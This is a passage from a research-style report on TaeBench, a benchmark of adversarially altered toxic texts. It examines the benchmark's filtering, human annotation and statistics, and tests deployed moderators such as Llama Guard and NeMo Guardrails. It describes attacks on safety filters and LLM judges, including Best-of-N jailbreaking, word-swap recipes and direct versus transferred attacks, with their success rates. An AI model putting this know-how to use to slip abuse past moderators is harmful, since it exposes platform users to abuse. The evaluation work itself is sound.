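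The experiments also show that a good score on a fixed test set can mislead. On a set of sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in, BERTScore distinguished the two kinds of change better than the Universal Sentence Encoder, with an AUC of 71.0% against 63.5%. When the same two models served as constraints, the Universal Sentence Encoder did better with all nine classifiers, though on some by very little. Morris measured this by varying the threshold and comparing how many ordinary examples and how many antonym examples each constraint admitted. The reversal may have to do with the number of changed words, since Morris suspects that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words.

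A search with a similarity constraint collects invalid examples that the similarity model mistakenly accepts. TaeBench's recipes instead search for text that a toxicity model labels benign. To the extent that this text also fools the models in TaeBench's toxicity filter, the filter loses valid toxic examples. The estimates above fit this explanation, since they suggest that the filter wrongly removed about 104,000 toxic texts and wrongly kept about 15,000 harmless ones.

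### How LLM judges perform on the output of attacks

Recent studies have tested LLM judges on a related task, deciding whether a chatbot's replies are harmful. Researchers who study attacks on chatbots send a chatbot harmful requests, often altered by an attack, and count the harmful replies. They use a judge model to label the replies because there are too many for people to read.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges with human labels. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to four open-weight chatbots, either directly or using one of four attacks. They labelled 2,370 of the replies themselves and contractors labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. Labels ranged from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

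The paper's figures for harmful replies are inconsistent. It reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The counts are almost certainly right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports fewer replies at each step up the scale. The three harmful levels can therefore hold at most three-fifths of the replies, which is less than 78%.

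Another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged every one of these replies as harmful, but people agreed with it on little more than a fifth of them. This selection left out the plain refusals that StrongREJECT recognised, so every harmless reply had already misled one model, which made the test unusually hard for the other four judges. Their accuracy here is therefore a poor guide to how they would do on chatbot replies in general. It is more relevant to TaeBench, where every text has also misled a model before it reaches the filter.

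The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. The results varied with the attack, the chatbot and the topic. The HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Choosing a different threshold would not have helped much, because the judges also ranked the replies badly. JailJudge's AUC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

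Some attacks benefit from a judge's errors. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, collects up to 10,000 replies and selects the one that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Each additional reply is another chance for the judge to mistake a harmless one for a harmful one. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. They also found that replies did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks went on, which suggests that part of an attack's apparent progress can be judge error.

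Judges do much better on less adversarial material. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that a dedicated safety classifier had 83.5% precision and 97.4% recall on 596 replies that people had labelled for HarmBench. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges had 81% to 94% precision but only 6% to 65% recall. A filter using the one with the highest recall would still discard about a third of the harmful replies, similar to the loss estimated for TaeBench.

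Other studies find that judges are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that minor changes to a reply that leave it just as harmful can raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that judges can still be manipulated, that their robustness depends on the prompt template as well as the model, and that no defence is best in every respect. Its tasks include translation, summarisation and coding, but not toxicity.

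A judge may also apply the wrong definition of toxicity. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test only how well judges agree with people on simple, fixed benchmarks. Their paper examines whether a judge can adopt a definition of safety other than its own. A toxicity filter needs this ability because platforms define toxicity differently. Even within TaeBench, the Mistral prompt and the annotators' guidelines use different definitions.

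Applying these results to short toxic comments requires inference. A chatbot's reply can run to several paragraphs, and the judge has to decide whether it helps with a harmful request, which may be unclear when the reply adds warnings or leaves out steps. A five-word insult is usually easier to judge. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are also specialised models from 2024, so a large current model might do better. The retrained toxicity classifier in TaeBench, with an AUC of 82.5%, clearly did better on its own test data than JailJudge did on Llama's replies. In both cases, though, the filter has to judge text that was selected because it misled another model.

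### Remedies and their costs

Zhu and colleagues' main protection is to keep a text only if both models label it toxic. This keeps out more harmless text than one model would, as long as the two make different mistakes. If each model wrongly labeled 40% of harmless texts toxic, 16% would get past both if their errors were independent, but 40% would if their errors were identical.

In TaeBench, the second model, Mistral, seems to have added little. If the retrained classifier's test data resembled the raw pool, its precision and recall imply that it accepts about 40% of harmless texts. By the estimate above, about 32% got past both models. On the same assumptions, the classifier alone would have kept about 347,000 texts, about 94.5% of them toxic. The published set has 264,672 texts, of which annotators rated 94.2% toxic. Adding Mistral would then have removed more than 80,000 texts without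 measurably raising the share that were toxic. The classifier probably did somewhat worse on the pool than on its test data, and sampling error could hide an improvement of a few percentage points from Mistral. But the classifier missed only 7% of the toxic texts in its test, so Mistral probably accounts for most of the 29% loss of toxic texts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason to expect little benefit from adding judges. The researchers took the replies that all the other judges got wrong and checked how often the remaining judge was right. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy should have stayed at its usual 51% to 59%. For three of the judges, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30%.

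A developer could also reverse the rule and discard a text only if both models label it harmless. This would keep most of the hard toxic examples, but also more of the harmless texts. The reversed rule is more reasonable for a filter than for a moderator because nearly nine in ten of the texts that reach TaeBench's filter are toxic, so a single "harmless" label is weak evidence that a text is harmless.

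Another remedy is to train the filter on adversarial text that people have labelled, which makes its training data more like the text it will have to judge. This raised the toxicity model's AUC from 75.2% to 82.5%. The labelling is expensive, though, because three annotators judged each text and a fourth settled disagreements, so 3,400 texts required more than 10,000 judgements for toxicity and as many for naturalness. The labelled texts also came from the same 25 recipes and three proxy classifiers as the rest of the pool, so the held-out scores don't measure how the filter would handle a new recipe. A developer who adds one should label some of its output first.

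People can also decide the uncertain cases directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a score for finding them. If p is the share of judges that label a text harmful, the score is

1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With four judges, the score is 1 when they all agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. Texts with low scores go to human readers. With only two judges, as in TaeBench, human readers get every text on which the judges disagree.

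If the classifier alone would have kept 347,000 texts in TaeBench, it labels more than 80,000 texts toxic that Mistral does not. Having three annotators read each of these would take about 250,000 judgements, roughly 25 times the work of labelling the toxicity training data. Labelling a random sample of 400 of the discarded texts would take far less work and would show what share was toxic to within about four percentage points. The toxic ones could also serve as a small, difficult test set.

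People who read only the disputed texts would miss the errors that the models share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several topics on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Human readers therefore also need to check some of the texts the models agree on, including those that both label harmless.

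## What do human annotators add, and how far do they agree?

Human labels are the only part of TaeBench's quality control that doesn't come from software. Zhu and colleagues used them to train two of the filter models, one for naturalness and one for toxicity, and then to check how many texts at each stage were natural and toxic. If the annotators consistently misjudge some kind of text, a filter trained on their labels learns the mistake and the check fails to detect it.

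### Three annotators and an adjudicator

The annotators belonged to an internal team in the United States. Three people judged each text's toxicity and three judged its naturalness, following written guidelines with worked examples. If the three did not all agree, a fourth person, the adjudicator, chose the label and could side with the minority. Most datasets use simpler rules. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that take a simple majority, 27 that call in extra annotators and nine that discard texts on which annotators disagree.

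The adjudicator's influence depends on how often the other three disagree, and Zhu and colleagues publish no figure for that. But the two are easy to relate. When three people answer yes or no and split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. If A is the average share of pairs that agree, then

share of texts the adjudicator decides = 3(1 − A) / 2.

An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gives some idea of what A might be. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 that differed only in their instructions. Every annotator labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The tweets came from the collection by Davidson and colleagues that also supplied TaeBench's tweet seeds. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The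 last column applies the formula above.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Texts an adjudicator would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 39% |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 41% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 9% |

Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators asked for their personal views. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same tweets, which suggests that people given only a short definition fall back on their own opinions.

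TaeBench's published toxicity guidelines contain a one-sentence definition, an instruction to follow it even if the annotator's own idea of toxicity is broader or narrower, and one worked example. They are closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. The annotators' special training may have made up for some of the difference, and TaeBench's pool, in which nearly nine in ten texts are toxic, may contain more clear cases than the tweets did. Without an agreement figure, readers cannot tell whether the adjudicator decided a tenth of the labels or nearly half.

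### How the question changes the answer

Morris and colleagues asked annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site, whether a change preserves a text's meaning. They rejected the site's ready-made "Semantic Similarity" form, which asks how "similar" two texts are. They don't report testing both wordings on the same texts, so the size of the wording's effect is unknown.

Showing annotators a text alone tests its validity, while showing it beside its seed tests preservation. Dyrmishi and colleagues kept the two tests apart, but TaeBench separates them less cleanly. Its form covers toxicity first and naturalness second, then reveals the seed in a third question, and annotators may consult the seed if a text is hard to understand. If the same people also judge toxicity, the seed could influence that answer too. For example, someone who has just read about "incompetent idiots" running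 Seattle may take "capable geeks" for sarcasm. Having different people judge toxicity would prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they did so.

The guidelines also let annotators look up unfamiliar words when they judge naturalness. Annotators who look up "blackguard" will learn that it is an insult, but many readers of the same comment would not find this out.

The layout of an annotation form can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset for offensive language and hate speech. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, which used the same definitions and differed only in the arrangement and order of the questions. Annotators marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 59.0% when they judged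 a whole batch for offensive language before going through it again for hate speech. The share marked as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the five versions.

An LLM judge's labels also depend on how the annotation task is designed. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models in 12 task designs. When a model repeated the same design, it gave nearly the same labels (median kappa 0.91), but changing the design lowered agreement to 0.76. In comparable designs, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much for models as for human annotators, and the share labelled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much. Asking about offensiveness and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about six percentage points but raised the models' share by almost three,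 so a developer can't test a design on people and assume that a model will react in the same way.

### Competing definitions of toxicity

TaeBench's annotators follow a broader definition of toxicity than the one given to its LLM judge, which covers only rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The annotators' definition includes sexual material, threats, propaganda, hate speech, harassment, graphic violence, child exploitation and other content that may cause psychological distress or promote harmful behaviour.

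The worked example, the request for sex advice, requires an even broader reading of this definition, because the definition mentions only sexually explicit material and the guidelines describe the activity as non-explicit. The form also calls every text a "prompt" and counts requests for toxic material as toxic. Someone may have written the form for chatbot requests and reused it for comments and tweets.

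These differences matter most for borderline texts, such as a tweet that mentions sex without insulting anyone. The estimate that the toxicity filter lost about 104,000 toxic texts uses the annotators' broad definition, so it may include texts that the judge classified correctly under its narrower one. Mistral's reported accuracy of 76% has the same ambiguity if Zhu and colleagues measured it against the annotators' labels.

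Under the broad definition, annotators can also label a failed attack toxic. Suppose a comment calls its opponents idiots and repeats a piece of propaganda, and a recipe changes "idiots" to "people". The insult is gone, but an annotator can still label the comment toxic because of the propaganda. A moderator whose policy covers only abuse would correctly allow it. The 88.5% of the raw pool that annotators called toxic may therefore include some texts whose abuse a recipe had removed. An operator using the set should have people relabel a sample under the operator's own policy.

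### What the "unsure" answers could have taught the filters

Zhu and colleagues removed the texts labelled "unsure" from both training sets, but in the published form only the naturalness question includes that option. The toxicity question offers only "yes" and "no". If the published form is complete, annotators had to guess when a text's toxicity was unclear, and the filter was trained on those guesses as firm labels. If annotators could also answer "unsure" about toxicity, the filter was trained without the unclear texts.

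Either way, the filter was not trained to recognise ambiguity, which word swaps often create. It would usually be best to discard unclear texts from a benchmark, because neither answer from a moderator would clearly be wrong. The removed labels could have helped to train a third category for unclear texts. About 440 texts are missing from the naturalness data and about 200 from the toxicity data, which is a small training set but may still be useful.

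Removing "unsure" answers can also make a pool look better than it is. Suppose annotators were unsure about the naturalness of 13% of the raw pool, as they may have been with the training texts, and the team left those answers out of its checks too. The reported 79.6% natural would then mean that annotators judged about 69% of the texts natural and about 18% unnatural, and couldn't decide on the rest.

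### How precise the checks on 200 texts are

Zhu and colleagues report that the whole pipeline raised the share of toxic texts by 5.64 percentage points and the share of natural ones by 6.36. They checked a random sample of 200 texts at each stage and give no margins of error. For a simple random sample of n texts with an observed share p, the 95% margin is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

To test whether two samples of the same size differ by more than chance, take

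z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n),

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | Raw pool | TaeBench | Gain, with 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated toxic | 88.5% ± 4.4 | 94.2% ± 3.2 | 5.6 points (0.2 to 11.1) | 2.0 |
| Rated natural | 79.6% ± 5.6 | 86.0% ± 4.8 | 6.4 points (−1.0 to 13.7) | 1.7 |

The gain in toxicity is just significant. The gain in naturalness is larger but not significant, because shares closer to 50% vary more from sample to sample. Testing two outcomes raises the probability that at least one will be significant by chance, and neither gain reaches the z of about 2.24 that the usual correction for this requires.

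The naturalness filter may well work, but 200 texts are too few to show that it does. A check would need about 550 texts per stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6.4 points. Estimating a share near 94% to within two points takes about 540 texts. The margins of error may also be wider than those in the table, since the samples may not have been simple random samples.

These margins account only for chance in which texts were sampled. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, changing the layout moved the share of tweets labelled offensive by more than seven points, more than either gain here. Comparisons between stages are safer than the individual percentages, provided that Zhu and colleagues used the same form throughout. Reiter and colleagues make this point about comparisons in general, but warn that it fails if the form affects one group of texts more than another. Annotators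 may look ahead to the seed more often for raw texts than for filtered ones, because raw texts are presumably garbled more often.

### Who the annotators are

Annotators who follow the same instructions can still disagree because of their beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive 15 posts were, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated those five posts as less offensive (correlation −0.513), while people who believed more strongly that hate speech harms its targets rated them as more offensive (correlation 0.451).

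A correlation of −0.513 means that this scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of those posts. The raters' race made less difference: Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59. Five hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for such numbers, so the team also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six people rating each post. In this larger set, the link with racist beliefs was weaker, and conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive than liberal raters did.

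Later work finds a similar pattern on other subjects. On comments about LGBTQ+ news, *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) reports that raters' politics affected their disagreement more than their sexual orientation did. Identity still matters, since *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined. But *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, argues that dividing annotators into members and non-members misses the variety of views within each community.

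Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, divided annotators this way on a large scale. They took posts from ToxiGen, the machine-written collection behind one of TaeBench's filter models, and added invented conversations around many of them. Three members of the group that a post targeted and three outsiders rated each of the 6,822 resulting items. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders more often saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. The opposite was true for posts about Asian people.

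Much of the 27.5% could be ordinary disagreement rather than a difference between the groups. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group. If annotators agree about that well on yes-or-no labels, two panels of three drawn from the same population would disagree on very roughly a fifth to a quarter of the items. The consistent direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference between the groups, which a statistical test of the ratings also supports.

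Zhu and colleagues say only that their annotators are US-based. Many datasets come with even less information. *Web(er) of Hate* finds that 78 datasets, more than half of those it covers, report no annotator demographics. A unanimous vote among three annotators doesn't show that other readers would agree, because people with similar views agree more easily. None of these studies used adversarial text, where old-fashioned substitutes such as "knucklehead" might cause further disagreement, for instance between older and younger readers.

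### Keeping the votes

Whether a dataset should keep such disagreement depends on its purpose. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which applies one stated policy. In prescriptive work, a disagreement means somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. Röttger and colleagues recommend prescriptive annotation for training moderators, since a platform needs its rules applied consistently. TaeBench's form is also prescriptive, but its definition ends by including any content that may cause distress, which leaves a lot to personal judgement.

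Sap and colleagues consider a majority vote inadequate for toxicity and suggest modelling the distribution of labels instead. A benchmark can do something similar by storing the votes. Let vᵢ be the share of annotators who call text i toxic, and let dᵢ be 1 if the moderator passes the text and 0 if it flags it. One possible score is

weighted miss rate = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ.

A classifier's failure to flag a text then counts as a full miss if all the annotators found the text toxic, and as two-thirds of a miss if two of three did.

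A simpler option is to report results by level of agreement. In an invented example, 100 texts have the final label "toxic", 60 by unanimous vote and 40 by a two-to-one vote. A moderator passes three of the first group and 16 of the second. Its miss rate is 19% with single labels and about 16% when texts are weighted by agreement. Reporting the groups separately gives 5% and 40%, which is more useful than either total because it shows that most of the misses are texts on which people also disagree, so the operator may need a clearer policy more than a better model.

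Three votes are a crude measure of agreement, though. A text that 80% of people would call toxic gets three toxic votes only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), so the split group will include some texts that most people find toxic. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution of labels takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. More annotators would measure the disagreement better but wouldn't reduce it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of just 0.24 on a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item.

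Other researchers predict the votes with a model. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes one that predicts how different groups of annotators would judge a text, depending on whom it targets. Such a model could extend a small set of votes to a large pool, but adversarial text might fool it too.

For TaeBench, storing votes would help only with the few thousand texts that people labelled, because filter models labelled the 264,672 published texts. But a few thousand is enough for a test set that includes the votes on each text, including the texts that went to the adjudicator.

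### The cost to annotators

If three people judged each text for each question, the training labels and the five stage samples required more than 26,000 readings, not counting the adjudicator's. Most of that text is abusive. Sap and colleagues note that moderating such content can cause significant psychological harm, but that full automation also has serious risks.

Zhu and colleagues told their annotators what the material might contain, including racism and sexual content, and obtained written consent before the work began. An ethics board approved the protocol. Sap and colleagues also had ethics approval and explicit consent, and paid above the minimum wage. These measures let people make an informed choice, but they don't reduce the amount of toxic text annotators read after agreeing. Zhu and colleagues mention no limit on daily exposure, no right to skip a text and no psychological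 support.

A team can cut some of the reading without losing precision. Under TaeBench's rule, once two annotators disagree, a third vote cannot make the result unanimous, so the text can go straight to the adjudicator. If pairs agree 73% of the time, this saves about 9% of the readings, but it also loses a vote that the team would need to report the distribution of votes. Removing exact duplicates before annotation saves reading without any such loss. Zhu and colleagues drew their training texts before filtering the pool, when nearly half of it was duplicates, so some annotators may have read the same text more than once.

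## What do filtered examples reveal about deployed moderators?

Zhu and colleagues ran the test portion of TaeBench through four moderators built by other organisations. Detoxify is an open-source toxicity classifier, and they used its "unbiased" version. Llama Guard 7B is the first version of Meta's model for screening chatbot conversations, and text-moderation-007 was a model behind OpenAI's moderation service. NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to a chatbot. They ran its checks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

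The table gives each moderator's false negative rate on the unaltered toxic seeds and on the adversarial texts. Of the adversarial texts, 38,539 came from Jigsaw comments and 15,989 from tweets.

| Moderator | Jigsaw seeds missed | Jigsaw adversarial texts missed | Tweet seeds missed | Tweet adversarial texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 7B | 43.83% | 77.22% | 26.78% | 67.37% |
| detoxify (unbiased) | 9.14% | 36.20% | 17.84% | 36.13% |
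| text-moderation-007 | 24.10% | 21.68% | 24.86% | 36.41% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5-turbo | not reported | 8.94% | not reported | 7.31% |

The figures for the adversarial texts alone are misleading, because much of what they measure is unrelated to the attacks. They make Llama Guard look nearly useless and NeMo Guardrails look excellent.

### Misses that predate the attack

Llama Guard missed 43.83% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before any recipe altered them, probably because it applies a different definition from Jigsaw's. According to Cloudflare's developer page *llamaguard-7b-awq*, the model classifies prompts and responses using a taxonomy of safety risks. Calling someone an imbecile is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but isn't much of a safety risk, so a moderator that lets it through may be applying its own policy correctly.

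The problem is clearer in the next version of the model, Llama Guard 2, which caught only about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025). The paper explains that the model's categories don't cover speech that is merely rude or offensive. Someone testing an attack on such a model could report a success rate above 90% without changing any of the comments.

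A reported success rate therefore needs the seed rate beside it. A simple way to combine the two is to assume that every seed a moderator missed stays missed after alteration. If S is the miss rate on seeds and A the miss rate on altered texts, then

share of caught seeds that the alteration hides = (A − S) / (1 − S).

The formula gives 59% for Llama Guard on Jigsaw comments and 55% on tweets. For detoxify it gives 30% and 22%, and for OpenAI's moderator it gives 15% on tweets. On Jigsaw comments, OpenAI's moderator missed more of the seeds than of the adversarial texts, so the formula gives −3%, which is impossible. Something must be wrong with using these seeds as the baseline.

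The problem is probably that the two sets of comments differ in how obvious their toxicity is. An attack starts only from seeds that the proxy classifier labels toxic, and similar classifiers in the ToxicTrap study caught 60% to 65% of the toxic Jigsaw test comments. The seed rate covers all the toxic comments, including the subtle ones that the proxies missed, while TaeBench contains altered versions of the more obvious ones. TaeBench's toxicity filter then removes more of the texts that are hard to recognise as toxic.

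The effect could be large. Suppose a proxy catches 60% of the toxic comments, and a moderator misses 10% of those and 45% of the rest, or 24% overall. The fair baseline for the altered texts is 10%, because their seeds are all comments the proxy caught. If the moderator missed 22% of the altered texts, the attacks would have more than doubled its miss rate, but comparing 22% with the overall 24%, as the published figures do, would show no increase. TaeBench stores the seed of every text, so anyone with access to a moderator can make the proper comparison by submitting each seed along with its altered version.

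Matching the seeds would not entirely remove the effect of differing definitions. Many of the tweets contain slurs, which a hate category covers. Once a recipe replaces the slur, the tweet may still be toxic under the broad definition TaeBench's annotators followed but no longer hateful under Llama Guard's. That could explain part of the rise from 26.78% to 67.37%. To find out, people would have to label a sample of the altered tweets under Llama Guard's own policy.

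### Correcting for mislabelled texts

By the annotators' ratings, about 5.83% of TaeBench's texts are not toxic. Call this share e, and suppose that the moderator correctly passes all of these texts and misses a share m of those that really are toxic. The test counts both as misses:

observed rate = e + (1 − e)·m.

Solving for the true miss rate gives

m = (observed rate − e) / (1 − e).

| Moderator | Jigsaw, observed | Jigsaw, corrected | Tweets, observed | Tweets, corrected | Jigsaw "misses" that were correct decisions |
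|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 7B | 77.22% | 75.8% | 67.37% | 65.3% | 8% |
| detoxify (unbiased) | 36.20% | 32.3% | 36.13% | 32.2% | 16% |
| text-moderation-007 | 21.68% | 16.8% | 36.41% | 32.5% | 27% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.94% | 3.3% | 7.31% | 1.6% | 65% |

The correction barely changes Llama Guard's result, but it removes almost two-thirds of NeMo's apparent misses on Jigsaw comments. As with unfiltered attacks, label errors distort results most for the strongest moderators. Two moderators with observed rates of 7% and 8% look nearly equal, but their corrected rates would be 1.2% and 2.3%. Comparing good moderators therefore requires a cleaner test set than finding bad ones does.

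One assumption behind the corrected figures is that the error share for TaeBench as a whole (e), estimated from a sample of about 200 texts, also applies to the Jigsaw and tweet test sets. Given sampling error alone, e could be anywhere from roughly 2.6% to 9.1%. Across that range, Llama Guard's corrected rate on Jigsaw comments stays between 75% and 77%, while NeMo's ranges from 6.5% down to zero.

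The other assumption is that the moderator passes every mislabelled text. This is doubtful for NeMo, which flags a lot of harmless text. If a moderator passes only a share s of the mislabelled texts, then

m = (observed rate − e·s) / (1 − e).

NeMo passed about 40% of the benign adversarial examples made from Jigsaw comments. If it passed the same share of the mislabelled texts, its true miss rate would be about 7.0%, so 3.3% is better read as the low end of a range. NeMo's lead over OpenAI's moderator is probably also smaller than it appears in the table, because OpenAI's moderator flags harmless text less often.

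### What a low miss rate costs

A moderator can achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. One that flagged 91% of all texts at random would miss about 9% of the toxic ones, the same as NeMo's observed rate on Jigsaw comments. TaeBench+ adds harmless texts that recipes altered until a proxy labelled them toxic, so evaluators can see how much of a low miss rate comes from indiscriminate flagging.

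The table gives each moderator's false positive rate on these texts and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of toxic texts it flags and the share of harmless texts it passes. Flagging texts at random gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, however many are flagged. The balanced accuracies were calculated for this report from the published rates, without the correction for label errors.

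| Moderator | Harmless texts flagged, Jigsaw (1,575) | Harmless texts flagged, tweets (126) | Balanced accuracy, Jigsaw | Balanced accuracy, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 7B | 3.49% | 3.17% | 59.6% | 64.7% |
| detoxify (unbiased) | 81.27% | 2.38% | 41.3% | 80.7% |
| text-moderation-007 | 33.40% | 2.38% | 72.5% | 80.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 60.30% | 49.60% | 65.4% | 71.5% |

OpenAI's moderator had higher balanced accuracy than NeMo on both sets. Zhu and colleagues call NeMo the best performer based on its miss rates, but it also flagged 60.30% of the harmless Jigsaw texts. Llama Guard missed most of the toxic texts and almost never flagged harmless ones, as one would expect from a model that flags only serious material.

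Balanced accuracy weights misses and false alarms equally, but few operators would. A children's game might accept many false alarms to keep abuse out, whereas a news site that blocked half of all harmless comments would probably drive commenters away. Operators need both error rates to make that choice, preferably at several thresholds. Detoxify, for instance, returns scores, so raising the threshold would reduce its false alarms and increase its misses. Zhu and colleagues report one pair of rates for each moderator and don't state the thresholds.

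NeMo's results also come from one configuration. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* explain that a developer can set up several of these checks, each with its own prompt and model. A check prompted to look for serious abuse would probably flag less than one prompted to look for anything impolite. Zhu and colleagues report that the checks used GPT-3.5-turbo but don't publish the prompt, so it is unclear whether the model or the prompt caused the false alarms.

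The false positive rates are also uncertain, because the harmless texts have no human ratings. If 10% of the Jigsaw-derived ones were toxic and the moderators were right to flag them, the actual false positive rate would be 55.9% for NeMo and 26.0% for OpenAI's moderator. The rates also apply only to texts that had already misled a proxy, and a moderator should do much better on ordinary harmless messages. Zhu and colleagues report miss rates on unaltered toxic seeds but no false positive rates on unaltered harmless ones, so the size of the difference is unknown.

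Of the 126 tweet-derived texts, detoxify and OpenAI's moderator each flagged three and Llama Guard flagged four. Three in 126 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 7%, so there are too few texts to distinguish these three moderators from one another, and the set shows only that NeMo flags far more than they do. The differences between moderators on the 1,575 Jigsaw texts are very large, and that sample is big enough to establish them.

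### What attacks on small classifiers can show

TaeBench's recipes queried only the proxy classifiers, not the four moderators. Missing a resulting text that really is toxic is still a failure, but catching one is much weaker evidence of how well a moderator would handle someone who tests messages on it directly.

Shen and colleagues measured the difference for hate speech. They started with 120 texts that all three target detectors had caught, so the miss rate on unaltered text was zero and definitions of hate speech can't explain the results. The table compares running TextFooler directly against each detector with running it against a stand-in classifier and then submitting the output to the real detector. The researchers tried two stand-ins for each detector.

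| Detector | Success, attacked directly | Direct successes still hateful | Valid success, calculated | Success on the stand-ins | Success of those texts on the real detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% | 99% to 100% | 38% to 47% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% | 96% to 100% | 25% to 33% |
| TweetHate | 97.5% | 85.7% | 84% | 97% to 98% | 21% to 50% |

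The valid success rates are rough because the researchers' quality check was small, but the direct attacks did far better than the transferred ones. OpenAI's moderation service let through between a quarter and a third of the transferred texts, close to the shares that text-moderation-007 missed in TaeBench (21.68% and 36.41%). So a similar model that looks fairly robust in TaeBench had almost no defence against a direct attack. If the labels are right, transfer results are best treated as a minimum estimate of a model's vulnerability.

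Furniturewala and Zubiaga found a similar gap for Llama Guard 2, using a word-replacement attack that needs full access to a model's internals. They attacked four small classifiers, two trained on Jigsaw comments and two on the machine-written ToxiGen collection, then tested the altered texts on Llama Guard 2. They counted a transfer only if Llama Guard 2 had judged the original text correctly, which removes most of the effect of differing definitions of toxicity. Between 8% and 15% of the ToxiGen texts and 2% to 3% of the Jigsaw texts transferred. A direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80% of the ToxiGen texts.

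They call the transfer from small classifiers negligible, but the overall rates understate transfer among toxic texts, which is what matters to a moderator. The sets also contain harmless texts, and Llama Guard 2 seldom starts to flag one because a word has changed. Among toxic texts, 31% to 42% transferred in ToxiGen, and 19% and 26% in Jigsaw. The Jigsaw figures seem to rest on fewer than 40 comments, because Llama Guard 2 caught so few of the 583 toxic ones before any words were changed.

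The 80% also needs to be read with care. Llama Guard 2 judged only about 69% of ToxiGen texts correctly before any attack, so unless the researchers attacked only those, their successes include texts it already got wrong. They also don't report any human check that the altered texts kept their labels. Still, the direct attack left Llama Guard 2 with about 3% accuracy on the texts where it succeeded, and the attacks on small classifiers did not bring accuracy nearly that low.

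How well an attack transfers also depends on how closely the moderator resembles the proxy. Detoxify is a set of models for all three of Jigsaw's toxic comment competitions, according to the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, and two of TaeBench's three proxies were also trained on Jigsaw comments. Detoxify's miss rate roughly quadrupled on Jigsaw comments, from 9.14% to 36.20%, but only doubled on tweets. It also flagged 81.27% of the harmless texts made from Jigsaw comments, which pushed its balanced accuracy on that set below the 50% expected from random flagging. A model scores below chance only if the texts exploit its particular mistakes, and the proxies probably learned the same mistakes from the same data.

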